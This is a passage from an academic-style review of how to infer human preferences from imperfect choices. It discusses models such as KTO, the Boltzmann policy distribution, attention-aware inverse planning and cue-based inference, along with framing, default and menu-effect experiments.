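It is less clear that KTO works because it reflects human psychology. Setting λ_U to twice λ_D, close to the loss aversion Tversky and Kahneman measured, lowered the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 30.5%, although it slightly raised a coding score. Ethayarajh and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't involve psychology. Because the curve is flat at both ends, KTO largely ignores answers whose labels strongly contradict the model's predictions, and many of those labels may be wrong. They write that the value function for gambles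 is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text. KTO also doesn't try to measure any particular rater's biases, so it is more a training method inspired by a choice model than an attempt to correct for those biases.

One of their theorems does bear on inference. It shows that comparisons cannot reveal how good or bad the answers seem to a person who judges them as prospect theory describes. Adding a constant to every answer's reward leaves comparisons unchanged, but it can turn losses into gains if the reference point stays fixed.

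Researchers have since found that training on a model's own fresh answers can give better results than training on a fixed set, as KTO does in its usual form. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, suggest that fresh answers are closer to what people perceive the model to be capable of. They added a version of the missing weighting function by limiting how far the probability of any word can move before that word stops affecting training. They also updated the reference model regularly. With both changes, training on fixed data matched training on fresh data at following instructions, though most of the gain came from updating the reference model. The method also helped with mathematics problems, where the reward depended on correctness and format and human perception seems irrelevant.

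### Errors that persist

A modeller can also allow for systematic error without specifying its cause. Suppose a man has three routes to work, and the observer knows that route B is the best. He takes route A from Monday to Thursday. Most people would predict route A for Friday, but the Boltzmann model still confidently predicts route B because it treats each day's error as independent.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the Boltzmann formula to policies instead of single actions or paths. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation, and its probability is

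P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

Before seeing any behaviour, the observer expects the person to have a good policy. Each action is then evidence about which policy the person has, so seeing them take route A four days in a row makes route A much more probable on the fifth. Errors can also be correlated across situations. For example, someone who passes an obstacle on the right when approaching from one direction may do something similar when approaching from another.

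There are far too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate them. The network takes a situation and a string of random numbers and gives the probability of each action, so each string defines a policy. The training favoured policies that earned high rewards and differed from one another. They then trained a second network on thousands of simulated runs to predict the next action from the previous ones. Neither step used human data, but the researchers had to know the reward.

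They tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens tested, the Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as an imitation model trained on other people's games, even though it could learn a player's habits only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

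Laidlaw and Dragan also used each model to train an artificial partner for the game. Partners trained with the policy model scored consistently better than partners trained with the Boltzmann model. Their teammate in these tests was a program trained to imitate people, but earlier work had found that scores with such a program correlate well with scores with real people. Surprisingly, partners that could remember their teammate's earlier actions did about as well as those that could not. So the benefit may have come from training with a wide range of plausible teammates more than from adapting to a particular teammate's habits.

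Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model which cannot predict behaviour when the reward is known is unlikely to recover the reward when it is unknown. They did not test whether their own model recovers rewards better. Recovering the reward would be harder than predicting behaviour. In the commuter example, four days of route A would look like a preference for route A if the observer did not already know that route B was best.

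### Overlooked objects

People also plan badly because they overlook things. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans as though only some of the objects on the road existed. The probability that she attends to a set of objects C is

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ nᵢ(C))

V(C) is the reward she would actually get by planning with only the objects in C in mind, and |C| is the number of those objects, representing the effort of attending to them. The last term is her bias, where nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i in C and λᵢ is her tendency to notice that type. A driver from southern California might have a negative λ for ice. In one example, a driver with a λ of −10 crosses the first patch of ice but avoids the second, while a driver with a λ of −100 crosses both and may slide into a parked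 car.

The paper simulated 1,000 drivers on a grid and tried to recover their biases from 125 trips each. It recovered the biases about ice and traffic cones well, but the bias about parked cars less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that even drivers inclined to ignore parked cars usually attend to them, and the bias therefore rarely affects what they do.

Banerjee and colleagues also asked whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain an inattentive driver's behaviour by assigning her an unusual reward. They supplied the true reward and let the algorithm fit a bonus for driving on ice, along with the amount of noise and the discount factor. The simulated driver had crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly crossed only the first and sometimes failed to reach her destination.

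A larger test used ten traffic scenes from recordings by Waymo, the self-driving car company. The method recovered three biases about the movement of other vehicles from about 12 minutes of driving per driver. But the drivers were again simulated, and they followed the same model that the method assumed. The tests therefore show that the calculation works when the model is true. Banerjee and colleagues call human data an important next step.

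### Unfamiliar options

Someone choosing films may not yet know which kinds she likes. She might try several genres before settling on thrillers, and an observer who treats all her choices as equally well informed will give the early ones too much weight. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove what an observer can infer about a person's preferences in such cases. The paper has no experiments.

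Their weakest assumption is that the chooser is a no-regret learner, meaning that the average gap in payoff between her choices and the best fixed choice shrinks to zero over time. An observer can learn her best option by predicting that it is whatever she chose last, but in general can learn nothing about the other options. If she watches thrillers every night, she may dislike everything else or like every genre equally, and observing her for longer will not show which.

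A chooser who makes Boltzmann errors reveals more. The viewer chooses according to her current estimate of each genre's reward, and her estimates gradually approach the truth. The observer counts how often she chooses each genre and uses the logarithm of the ratio between two counts to estimate the difference in reward. If β is 1 and she has watched 70 thrillers, 20 comedies and 10 horror films, then thrillers are worth about log(70/20) = 1.25 more to her than comedies, and comedies about 0.69 more than horror films. Her early experiments distort these figures, but their share of the total shrinks as she watches more films. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an upper bound on the observer's error, but the bound becomes loose if the viewer hardly ever picks some genre.

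A noisier viewer's preferences are easier to infer because the comedies she occasionally chooses are the only evidence of how she ranks comedies against horror. The result also depends on the noise having exactly the Boltzmann form with a known β, and on the viewer eventually learning her own tastes perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real people fall short of this.

### Rules of thumb

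In the examples so far, a researcher specified the form of the error and estimated its size. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, leave more of the form open. Their data come from 55 people who repeatedly decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as each patient's number of dependents and the years of life they would gain. In their model, people first simplify each fact by a rule of their own and then add up the results:

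P(patient 1 over patient 2) = σ(Σ [hᵢ(patient 1) − hᵢ(patient 2)])

Here hᵢ is the rule for fact i. If every rule is a straight line, this is the Bradley–Terry model with reward as a weighted sum of features. Cousins and colleagues allow any rule that never changes direction, so h could rise sharply from zero dependents to one, then stay flat. The rule for one fact can also depend on the value of another fact.

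For one participant, the fitted rules suggested that having any dependents mattered much more than how many, that years of life gained counted only for patients with no dependents, and that past crimes hardly mattered. The model predicted 78% of this person's held-out choices, against 76% for straight-line rules. Across all participants, both models averaged 90% in the first study, and the new one averaged 90% against 89% in the second. Its lead was larger on simulated people who followed known rules of thumb, at 89% against 85%. So the method can find such rules when they exist, but the human data provide little evidence that these rules describe people's thinking better than straight lines do.

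Even if the rule is accurate, it remains unclear whether it belongs to the planner or the reward. Someone who ignores the difference between one dependent and three may be saving effort (planner) or may sincerely believe that the number is irrelevant (reward). The model also gives each patient a single score that does not depend on the other patient, so it cannot represent someone whose view of a patient depends on who the other patient is.

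### Naming each bias in advance

People have many biases, and a model can correct only for those its designer thought of. The grid-world model covers impatience and false beliefs but not a taste for long walks, so if a woman takes a longer route for the scenery, the model might infer that she is avoiding doughnuts. The human judges could consider enjoyment of the walk because the experimenters listed it as an explanation. Banerjee and colleagues likewise fix their list of attentional biases beforehand and leave out every other kind of bias. A bias may also be weaker, absent or reversed outside the setting where psychologists measured it. In KTO, for example, human-like loss aversion gave a poor reasoning score. Researchers have tried to avoid listing biases by learning the planner from data, but they then have to tell an odd planner from an odd reward.

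Defenders of the approach can reply that pure noise is also an assumption about human error, and often a worse one. The best evidence for this comes from Overcooked, where Laidlaw and Dragan did not know why the players made mistakes. Merely assuming that the mistakes would persist improved their predictions from useless to nearly as good as those from imitation. Their policy model also did well in a simulation where part of that assumption was false. Some simulated apple-pickers chose at random, on every trip, which way to go round an obstacle. The policy model still predicted them better than the Boltzmann model did, because it picked up another regularity, that they never turned back halfway.

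This supports the reply for prediction when the reward is known. Inferring an unknown reward is riskier because an observer who assumes the wrong bias can mistake a real preference for an effect of that bias. Separate evidence is needed to show whether knowing someone's biases helps with that inference. An observer can consider several explanations, as Evans and colleagues do when they divide the probability among temptation, false belief, preference and noise, but this protects her only if one of the explanations she considers is roughly right.

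## Choice as inference from cues

Most of the planners described so far know what each option is worth to them but make mistakes in acting on that knowledge. A diner at a restaurant she has never tried doesn't know what its salad is worth to her, so she has to estimate it, partly from the menu.

Cunningham (2024), in *Bloodhounds and Bulldogs*, treats choice as a judgment of this kind. Let v be what an option would really be worth to the chooser, and let x₁, …, xₙ be the cues she can observe, such as the price, the wording of the menu and the default side dish. She never observes v, so she chooses the option with the highest estimate

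v̂ = E[v | x₁, …, xₙ]

which is the average value, in her experience, of options that come with those cues.

Suppose fries are worth 6 to the diner. The salad is worth 10 if it is good and 4 if it is ordinary, and she thinks the two are equally likely. She also believes restaurants make salad the default 80% of the time when it is good and 30% of the time when it is ordinary. If salad is the default, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it is good to 73% and its estimated value to 8.4, so she keeps it. If fries are the default, the chance falls to 22% and the estimate to 5.3, so she keeps the fries. She has made no error in either case, and her tastes have not changed. An observer who assumed that she knew the value of both dishes would infer opposite preferences from the two meals.

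The model's main prediction is about the direction in which a cue moves judgment. Hold the other cues fixed and increase xᵢ. The estimate is an average over cases with the same cues, so it rises if, among cases that are otherwise alike, a higher xᵢ goes with a higher v:

dv̂/dxᵢ > 0 if and only if corr(v, xᵢ | other cues) > 0

The equivalence is exact when the relationship is a straight line. The condition on the other cues matters because a cue may add no information to them. Expensive wine may be better on average, but a shopper who has read reliable reviews may learn nothing more from the price, in which case the price should not affect her estimate. Cue validity is the strength of the relationship in the environment where people learned to use the cue.

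### What frames, defaults and menus reveal

A frame can be a cue because speakers don't choose their words at random. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. The beef labels "75% lean" and "25% fat" are logically equivalent, but they are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to her choice from which label the speaker used. If she can infer something relevant, the frame has leaked information.

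The leaked information is usually a comparison. According to *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018), speakers tend to describe a thing by how much of a quality it has when that amount is higher than before or higher than usual. For example, they are more likely to call a container half empty if it used to be full. A doctor who quotes a survival rate may therefore be implying that the treatment does better than the alternatives. If so, the frame should matter less to a patient who already knows the survival rate of the standard treatment.

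A default can reveal what its designer would recommend. If officials who favour organ donation tend to make donation the default, a citizen who is unsure about donating can reasonably give the default some weight. How much weight depends on who set it. A pre-ticked box for travel insurance may be better evidence that the insurance is profitable for the airline than that the traveller needs it. McKenzie and colleagues note that defaults can backfire when people doubt the motives behind them.

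Menus carry information about other people's tastes. Cunningham, in a 2016 essay on relative thinking, imagines a host who offers a guest a poached egg or gruel for breakfast. The guest can infer that the gruel must be pretty good. Kamenica (2008), in *Contextual Inference in Markets*, models a version of this inference in which firms choose their product lines for profit. For example, a shopper might not understand camera specifications but know that her needs are about average. If the shop stocks a full range to suit its customers, she can infer that the middle camera is probably right for her. If fixed costs have kept one model off the shelf, the shorter menu is less informative and she has to rely on her prior beliefs. She may therefore choose the middle camera from the full range but reject it when it is one of only two, a pattern known as the compromise effect.

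Firms can exploit this inference. In extracts from the paper posted on the blog Overcoming Bias, Kamenica shows that a firm may stock an expensive model that loses money by itself because it increases demand for the firm's other models. A long menu can put off a shopper who doesn't know her own tastes. Firms introduce the most popular varieties first, so a variety picked at random from a long list is less likely to suit her than one picked from a short list.

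Inferences from menus can produce a cycle of choices. McKenzie and colleagues describe three sound systems rated on three invented attributes, so nobody knows in advance what counts as a high score. System A beats B on two attributes, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A chooser who sees one pair at a time can judge what counts as a high score only from that pair, so if the attributes seem equally important, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Provided she remembers little of the earlier pairs, each choice is reasonable given the evidence she has, and an observer would be wrong to conclude that her preferences are cyclic.

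McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose replacing the usual tests of consistency with a test called dynamic coherence. A researcher measures how a context changes people's beliefs and, separately, how those beliefs change their preferences. If these two effects together explain the context's effect on choice, the chooser counts as consistent, even if she violates description invariance or the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

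### Cues that people know to be irrelevant

Suppose the diner learns that the kitchen set its default by tossing a coin. The default is now uninformative, so she should value the salad at 7 whichever dish comes with the meal. Conscious inference therefore cannot explain the results of several experiments, cited in Cunningham's 2015 paper on hierarchical aggregation, in which framing effects persisted even though researchers had openly randomised the frame.

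Cunningham's *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* (2017) uses the analogy of a blind man and his guide dog. Someone tells the man that the crossing light is broken and changes colour at random. The dog doesn't know this and still pulls him forward when the light is green. The dog also sees the traffic, and the man cannot tell how much of the pull is due to the light. It is therefore sensible for him to follow the dog at least partly, so the light still affects when he crosses.

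The formal version has two stages. A fast system turns the cues x into a single judgment of value, E[v | x]. The conscious mind receives that judgment but cannot inspect what went into it, and it also has knowledge z that the fast system cannot use. Cunningham calls this encapsulated inference. The person ends up with the estimate on the left, whereas someone who could pool all the information would have the one on the right:

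E[v | E[v | x], z] ≠ E[v | x, z]

A simplified case of the 2015 model shows how a bias arises. A woman views a flat on a sunny day and gets a good feeling worth 4, of which 3 comes from the sunshine and 1 from the kitchen. She knows that the weather is no reason to rent a flat, but she feels only the total. If, as far as she knows, the weather and the kitchen affect her feelings about equally, her best guess is that half of the feeling is due to the kitchen, so she values the flat at 2. On a grey day the weather contributes −3, the total is −2, and she values the same flat at −1. The correct value is 1 on both days. She discounts the weather as well as she can, but her estimates still differ by three units between the two days.

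A bias of this kind requires, roughly, three conditions.

- The fast system has information that the conscious mind does not expect. Here, the weather affects her feelings more than she realises. If she knew that it had added 3, she could subtract it.
- The conscious mind has information that the fast system does not expect. If the weather mattered as much for flats as it does for most things, her feeling would need no correction.
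- The two pieces of information interact, so that one changes the meaning of the other. A cut in the rent does not interact with her feeling in this way, because she can add its value to the feeling without knowing what the feeling is made of.

Fog seems to meet all three conditions. Blurred objects are usually far away, and Cunningham cites a study in which fog made vehicles look 60% more distant on average. Drivers know when it is foggy, so they could correct for this if they knew how much blur affected their perception of distance. But when Cunningham asked 40 people online about fog, half said either that it made no difference or that it made cars look closer. The survey was tiny, but it suggests that many people don't even know which way to correct.

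### Consistent within a choice, inconsistent between choices

If the woman sees the same flat on both a sunny and a grey day, she can compare her two feelings, 4 and −2. Only the weather has changed, so she can work out that it adds or subtracts 3 and that the flat is worth 1. The model predicts that an irrelevant cue will have less effect when people judge options side by side, and none if the options differ only in that cue. Someone might be more willing to buy a toy at $10 with free shipping than the same toy at $7 plus $3 shipping when she sees only one of the offers, but she should be indifferent when she sees both.

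It is harder for people to tell how one attribute affects their choice when the options also differ in other ways. For example, a recruiter with an unconscious preference for men may be indifferent between two CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. She may still favour the man when one applicant has a PhD and the other an MBA, because she cannot separate the effect of sex from the effect of the degree.

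For similar reasons, people should rarely choose a dominated option, meaning one that is worse than another option in some respect and better in none. The conscious mind can see that the dominated option must be worth less, whatever weights the fast system is using. Cunningham cites experiments on gambles by Carbone and Hey in which people chose a dominated option 0.3% of the time but were inconsistent on 12% of the pairs they saw twice. The prediction has limits, since people do choose dominated gambles when the gambles have many outcomes or when they have to combine several, and every wrong answer on a mathematics test is a dominated choice. Cunningham claims that when options are simple and stakes are high, dominated choices are rare but inconsistencies between choices remain.

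The Boltzmann model fits this pattern poorly. If β is 1 and each dollar is worth one unit, it predicts that people will take $10 over $11 27% of the time. Increasing β enough to eliminate these mistakes would also eliminate most of the inconsistency in difficult choices.

### When the fast system has its own preferences

In encapsulated inference, the fast system and the conscious mind are both estimating v. They disagree only because they have different information. Cunningham adds a second possibility, encapsulated preferences, in which the fast system also affects the decision directly:

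decision value = λ E[v | x] + (1 − λ) E[v | E[v | x], z]

The number λ is the share of the decision that the conscious mind cannot override. Suppose a tourist comes to a glass bridge over a gorge. Her fast system responds to the sight of the drop and values crossing at −10. She knows that the bridge is safe and consciously values crossing at 2. If λ is 0.3, the weighted total is −1.6 and she does not cross. With encapsulated inference alone, λ would be zero and she would cross. Cunningham compares the fast system in encapsulated inference to a bloodhound, which leads its owner towards something they both want to find, and the fast system in encapsulated preferences to a bulldog, which drags its owner where it wants to go.

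The two cases call for different ways of inferring values. If only information is encapsulated, there is a single v, and observers can estimate it better by watching people choose when they have better information, are in familiar situations or can make the right comparisons. This may not help much with the tourist, who already knows the bridge is safe. If an observer treats her refusal to cross as an informed choice, he will infer that she doesn't want to reach the other side.

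Other behaviour can reveal the conflict, because people with encapsulated preferences should try to avoid situations that trigger them. For example, they look away from the needle when giving blood, or buy a house partly to force themselves to save. The hyperbolic discounter in the previous section also avoided temptation, but her temptation depended on how soon she could eat the doughnut. An encapsulated preference depends on what a person can see or smell, so a croissant should tempt them more when they smell it than when they read its name on a menu, even if the delay is the same.

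The fast system's contribution is not always clearly a mistake. Someone may start drinking coffee to stay awake and come to enjoy the smell for its own sake, which Cunningham describes as a means turning into an end. An observer who corrected for the smell's influence on choices because it no longer predicted anything useful would leave out something the person values.

### Why a worse option can be informative

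A menu can be informative even if the chooser knows nothing about who wrote it. In *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016), the chooser is uncertain about her own arithmetic. Suppose she must choose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15. The expected values are $9.96 and $10.05, too close to tell apart by quick mental calculation. The menu then gains a decoy, a 78% chance of $10. The first gamble beats the decoy on both chance and prize, while the second has a bigger prize but a worse chance. People tend to move towards the first gamble when the decoy is present, which is known as the attraction effect.

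Howes and colleagues assume that the chooser makes two observations, a noisy calculation of each gamble's expected value and a set of simple comparisons, such as which gamble has the biggest prize. She then chooses the gamble with the highest expected value given both. The comparisons are useful because their errors are partly independent of the errors in her calculation. In simulations, choosers who used both observations showed attraction effects and earned more than choosers who used the noisy calculation alone. When the calculation was perfectly accurate, the attraction effects disappeared because the comparisons added no information.

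They give a short proof that an option nobody would choose can still provide information about the value of another option. Let A, B and D be three options whose values are independent draws from the same distribution. With no other information, B is better than A with probability 1/2. Suppose the chooser then learns only that B is better than D. Of the six possible rankings, three remain: B > A > D, B > D > A and A > B > D. B is better than A in two of these, so the probability rises to 2/3.

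The proof depends on D being a random draw. In attraction experiments, the researcher chooses a decoy that is slightly worse than one of the options. That option would beat its decoy whatever the option was worth, so a chooser who knew how the researcher had built the menu should ignore the comparison. Under the model, the attraction effect could therefore come from a habit that works well on ordinary menus, even if the habit doesn't help in the laboratory.

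The model also matched people's choices in a control condition, where both main options had a bigger prize than the decoy and neither gained from its presence. It did less well with phantom decoys, which are better than one of the options but unavailable. The model predicts that a phantom will make people less likely to choose the option it beats. One study of gambles found this, but studies of consumer products often found the opposite. The model also implies that decoys should matter less when one option is clearly better, since a noisy calculation is then good enough. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2016) found that large differences in expected value eliminated the attraction effect.

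In the Boltzmann model, random error enters after the chooser has valued the options, so a third option cannot change the odds between the first two. In the model of Howes and colleagues, the error is in the valuation itself, and the chooser allows for it by taking the other available options into account.

### Attention and salience

Other researchers explain context effects by what people notice. In models of inattention, people perceive the options imperfectly and may miss a shipping charge or a tax. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012) propose in *Salience and Consumer Choice* that people attend to the attributes that differ most from the average of the choice set and give them too much weight. An expensive wine on the list can change how much a diner cares about price without changing what she believes about any of the wines.

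These accounts make different predictions:

| Choice model | Does an irrelevant frame shift choices? | Does the shift survive if people know the frame is random? | Are dominated choices common? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann errors with fixed rewards | No | No shift to survive | Yes, if the options are close in value |
| Randomly varying preferences | No | No shift to survive | No |
| Inattention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
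| Conscious inference | Yes | No | No |
| Encapsulated inference | Yes | Yes | No |

Incentives can also help distinguish inattention from encapsulated inference. If people miss a shipping charge because they aren't paying attention, higher stakes should make them look harder and reduce the bias. In encapsulated inference, higher stakes reduce the bias only until the person is concentrating, because no amount of effort reveals what went into the feeling.

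Salience is harder to separate from inference, since an attribute that stands out may also be informative. The model by Bordalo and colleagues uses an attribute's distance from the average to calculate how much it stands out, but then applies the resulting weight to the attribute's absolute level. Cunningham thinks this is a mistake that leads to some strange predictions about decoys. The objection is only to one formula, which a salience model could drop.

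*Learning What to Want* makes the more radical argument that there is no stable v to infer, because value depends on context. It proposes a test in which people choose from a pair, then from a larger menu that reverses their preference, then from the original pair again. If they learned something about a stable value from the larger menu, they should keep their new preference. If value depends on context, they should return to their old one. The paper cites repeated context effects as evidence for its view. But people would also return to their old preference if they forgot what they had learned from the larger menu, or if their fast system evaluated each menu afresh, so this result would not be decisive evidence that value depends on context.

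### The failure of behavioural laws

The models in the previous section added named biases to a rational planner. Cunningham doubts that such biases are stable enough to be modelled this way, and argues that researchers keep finding a pattern in one experimental task, calling it a law of behaviour, and then discovering that it fails or reverses in another. For example, people sometimes believe that a run of wins makes another win less likely (the gambler's fallacy) and sometimes that it makes one more likely (the hot-hand fallacy). They also give too much weight to small probabilities in some experiments and neglect rare events in others. Cunningham thinks people are mostly responding sensibly to the cues in each situation, so their behaviour reveals more about the environment than about how the brain is built.

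Some theories of relative thinking propose that people become less sensitive to an attribute such as price when the options vary more widely in it, while others propose that they become more sensitive. Cunningham once proposed a third law, that people become less sensitive when the quantities are larger, but now argues that each law describes an inference that is reasonable only in some settings. For example, someone who sees a 10,000-kronor banknote can infer that one krona isn't worth much, but only if she doesn't already know what a krona is worth.

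Suppose a job-seeker is choosing between a job that pays $100,000 with 199 days off and one that pays $110,000 with 189 days off, and a third job is added that pays $105,000 with 189 days off. To Cunningham, the third job makes the $110,000 job more attractive, because the job-seeker can now infer from the menu that ten days off are worth between $5,000 and $10,000. The third job doesn't change the range of salaries or days off, so a law based on ranges predicts no effect. Cunningham, whose intuition is the only evidence for this example, says that the evidence on nearly all such menu effects is of very low quality.

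One objection to cue-based accounts is that they can explain any pattern of behaviour, because some set of beliefs would always make it sensible. A preference for the middle option can be attributed to a belief that the middle is usually a safe choice, and a preference for an extreme option to a belief that extremes are usually made for enthusiasts. Encapsulation gives the theorist more freedom, because an effect can be called conscious inference if it disappears under randomisation and encapsulated if it persists. Cunningham concedes that the relevant correlations are often hard to measure and leaves open exactly which information belongs to which system.

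The best reply is that researchers can measure cue validity independently of the choices they want to explain. They can ask speakers to describe treatments of known quality and count how often they use each frame. McKenzie and colleagues report an experiment in which people played policymakers. Those who favoured organ donation were much more likely to make it the default, which showed that the default was informative before anyone had to respond to it. Researchers can also measure inferences separately. In *The Role of Inference in Context Effects* (1997), Prelec and colleagues asked people where products stood in the market, then asked them to choose a week later. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (2026), Holmes, Wu and colleagues used invented groups to measure how well people detected the implications of a sentence, and found that people who were better at this were more susceptible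 to a framing effect.

Another check is to find a setting where the correlation reverses and see whether the behaviour does too. Cold objects feel heavier than objects at skin temperature, which Cunningham attributes to heavier objects drawing more heat from the hand. When objects are hotter than the hand, heavier ones transfer more heat to it, so hot objects should also feel heavier, and they do. Similarly, a rat that has just eaten the cheese in one passage of a maze is less likely to go back there, because the cheese is gone. This contradicts the old law that animals repeat whatever they have been rewarded for.

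This reply works well for frames and defaults, because researchers can observe how speakers choose frames and how designers choose defaults. It is much weaker when the relevant environment is a person's whole history as a shopper, or the evolutionary past that supposedly explains the fear of glass bridges. In those cases, a matching correlation found after the fact is only a hypothesis.

Cunningham proposes an experiment that would avoid this problem by creating the environment in the laboratory. Researchers first show people options whose colour predicts their value, with blue options better for some participants and worse for others. They then tell participants that colour no longer predicts value and ask for new judgments. If encapsulated inference is right, participants who see one option at a time will still favour the colour they learned was better, while those who see two options that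 differ only in colour will judge them equal. It would count against the theory if colour had no effect on the separate judgments, or if it had just as large an effect when participants saw the options together.

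## Experiments on frames, defaults and menus

If people treat frames, defaults and menus as cues, these contexts should carry information about value, and people should draw sensible inferences from them. Experiments support both claims fairly well. It is harder to show that these inferences explain why choices change with context, because people form beliefs and preferences at almost the same time, and the context could affect each separately.

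### Passing beliefs from one person to another

In 2014 Sher and McKenzie separated beliefs from preferences using a hiring problem that McKenzie and colleagues describe in their 2018 review. Two programmers with the same degree from the same university apply for a job. Candidate A has a 3.8 grade average and has written 10 programs in a language called YT, while candidate B has a 3.1 average and has written 70. YT is fictitious, so nobody knows whether 10 programs is a lot. People who see both candidates offer B the higher salary, but when each person sees only one candidate, A gets the higher average offer. This violates procedure invariance, because the ranking depends on how the researcher asks for it.

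The psychologist Christopher Hsee, who reported the reversal in 1996, argues that it occurs because people give an unfamiliar attribute more weight when they can compare two values of it. Sher and McKenzie thought that the menu might instead change people's beliefs. Someone who sees only B cannot tell whether 70 programs is impressive, but someone who sees both candidates knows that at least one applicant has written far fewer, and may conclude that B is well above average and A well below.

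To test this, they split the task between two groups, which they call a modeler–recipient design. Modelers saw A, B or both, and estimated the average and range of YT experience among applicants. Each recipient saw one modeler's estimates and a single candidate, then set a salary. No recipient compared two candidates, so the change in weighting that Hsee proposed could not affect them. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) reports that the recipients' salaries still showed the reversal.

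The participants therefore pass the test of dynamic coherence even though they fail the test of procedure invariance. The result shows that beliefs are enough to produce the reversal, but a change in weighting could still have contributed when people saw both candidates. An invented programming language is also close to the most favourable case for the theory, because participants can learn about the language only from the menu.

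### How speakers choose frames

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, describe a 2006 experiment on how speakers choose a frame. Participants rolled a die six times and then described the outcome. Each die had either five white sides and one black, or five black sides and one white. Without telling participants, the researchers had weighted the dice so that either kind could produce the same outcome. When black and white came up three times each, 83% of the people whose die had one black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five black sides.

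People therefore tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected. A listener who thought the two kinds of dice equally likely and then heard someone count the black rolls should raise the probability that black was the rare colour from 50% to 70%.

McKenzie and Nelson found the same tendency in 2003, using written questions about cups of water and medical treatments, and listeners could infer the usual level from the speaker's choice of words. Frames can also reveal a speaker's more general attitude. In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or hopeless, with the same proportion of successful projects in both versions. They were much more likely to quote the success rate when the team was brilliant. An earlier study by other researchers had found that people gave less money to a team when they read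 about its failures instead of its successes, which looks less foolish given that speakers tend to quote success rates for better teams.

As well as comparison, Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman (2021), in *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*, examine speakers' preference for mentioning whichever part is larger. If 85% of patients survive a treatment, a doctor might quote the survival rate out of habit, whatever she thought of the treatment. Quoting the 15% mortality rate goes against that habit, so it should be more informative about her opinion. If listeners allow for this, the survival frame should raise their opinion of the treatment only a little, and the mortality frame should lower it much more.

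Listeners seem to respond to frames without noticing. Sher and McKenzie gave participants one full glass of water and one empty glass and asked them, "just to get things started", to pour water from one into the other and set out a "half-full" glass. Other participants were asked for a "half-empty" glass instead. After pouring, both glasses were half full, but participants more often chose the originally full glass when asked for a half-empty one. Questionnaires showed that they had no idea the researchers were testing how they interpreted the words. This fits the theory of encapsulated inference, in which people draw conclusions without conscious access to the reasons.

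### Shots made and shots missed

Leong and colleagues used the modeler–recipient design to test whether such inferences change evaluations. They asked 414 students to imagine recruiting for a college basketball team. A control group read about a high-school player who either "made 40% of his shots" or "missed 60% of his shots", then rated his value to the team from 0 to 10. The average rating was 4.93 with the "made" wording and 3.42 with the "missed" wording. The difference of 1.51 points is 0.81 standard deviations (d = 0.81), which psychologists usually regard as large.

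Modelers read the same descriptions but estimated how a typical high-school player performs. Of those who read about shots made, 55% thought that the typical player made fewer than 40% of his shots, compared with 28% of those who read about shots missed. The average estimates were 42% and 49%, respectively. So modelers took "made" as a sign that the player was better than his peers and "missed" as a sign that he was worse.

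Each recipient then read one modeler's estimate, followed by a neutral description of a player who had made 40% of his shots and missed 60%. Recipients rated him 5.50 on average if their estimate came from the "made" group and 4.46 if it came from the "missed" group (d = 0.40). Every recipient read the same description, so only the estimates could have produced this difference.

The evidence for the first step is a little fragile. All the descriptions called the player's performance "quite unusual", which discouraged modelers from repeating his figure but may also have exaggerated their inferences. Eight modelers repeated it anyway, and Leong and colleagues excluded them. With those eight included, the difference between the average estimates falls just short of statistical significance, though the difference between the recipients' ratings remains significant.

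A critic could also accept the chain but argue that it starts with the pleasant associations of "made", which might make this player seem good and typical players seem worse by contrast. Leong and colleagues concede that their first experiment doesn't rule this out, but they reply that people draw the same kind of inference about dice and cups of water, where neither description is better than the other.

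Their second experiment tested whether people who already know what is typical pay less attention to the frame. They asked 364 people online to rate a player described as having made 60% or missed 40% of his free throws, and then gave them a six-question quiz on the NBA, the main American professional league. People who follow the league would know that 60% is poor, since only six of 122 players did worse that season. The fitted framing effect was 2.27 points for people who got every question wrong and 0.56 for people who got every question right. The same people also rated a medical treatment described by its survival or mortality rate. The framing effect for the treatment barely changed with basketball knowledge, from 2.46 points to 2.38, so the basketball fans were not simply less susceptible to framing in general.

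This is good evidence against a pure association account, in which "missed" should sound bad to experts too. But the researchers measured knowledge rather than assigning it, so people who knew more about basketball may have differed in other ways. In an unplanned analysis, the predicted pattern appeared among women, while men showed no framing effect whatever their quiz score. In the first experiment, self-reported knowledge made no detectable difference, although only 9% of those students called themselves very knowledgeable.

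### Noticing a cue and rejecting it

People can understand what a frame implies and still reject it. Holmes and colleagues, who link framing effects to skill at detecting implications, had 597 American adults read a report that girls and boys perform equally well at mathematics. In one version, girls did "just as well as" boys, and the other version reversed the order. The group named second sounds like the standard the other is measured against. Participants then said which sex they thought was naturally more skilled, and which part of the report had influenced them most.

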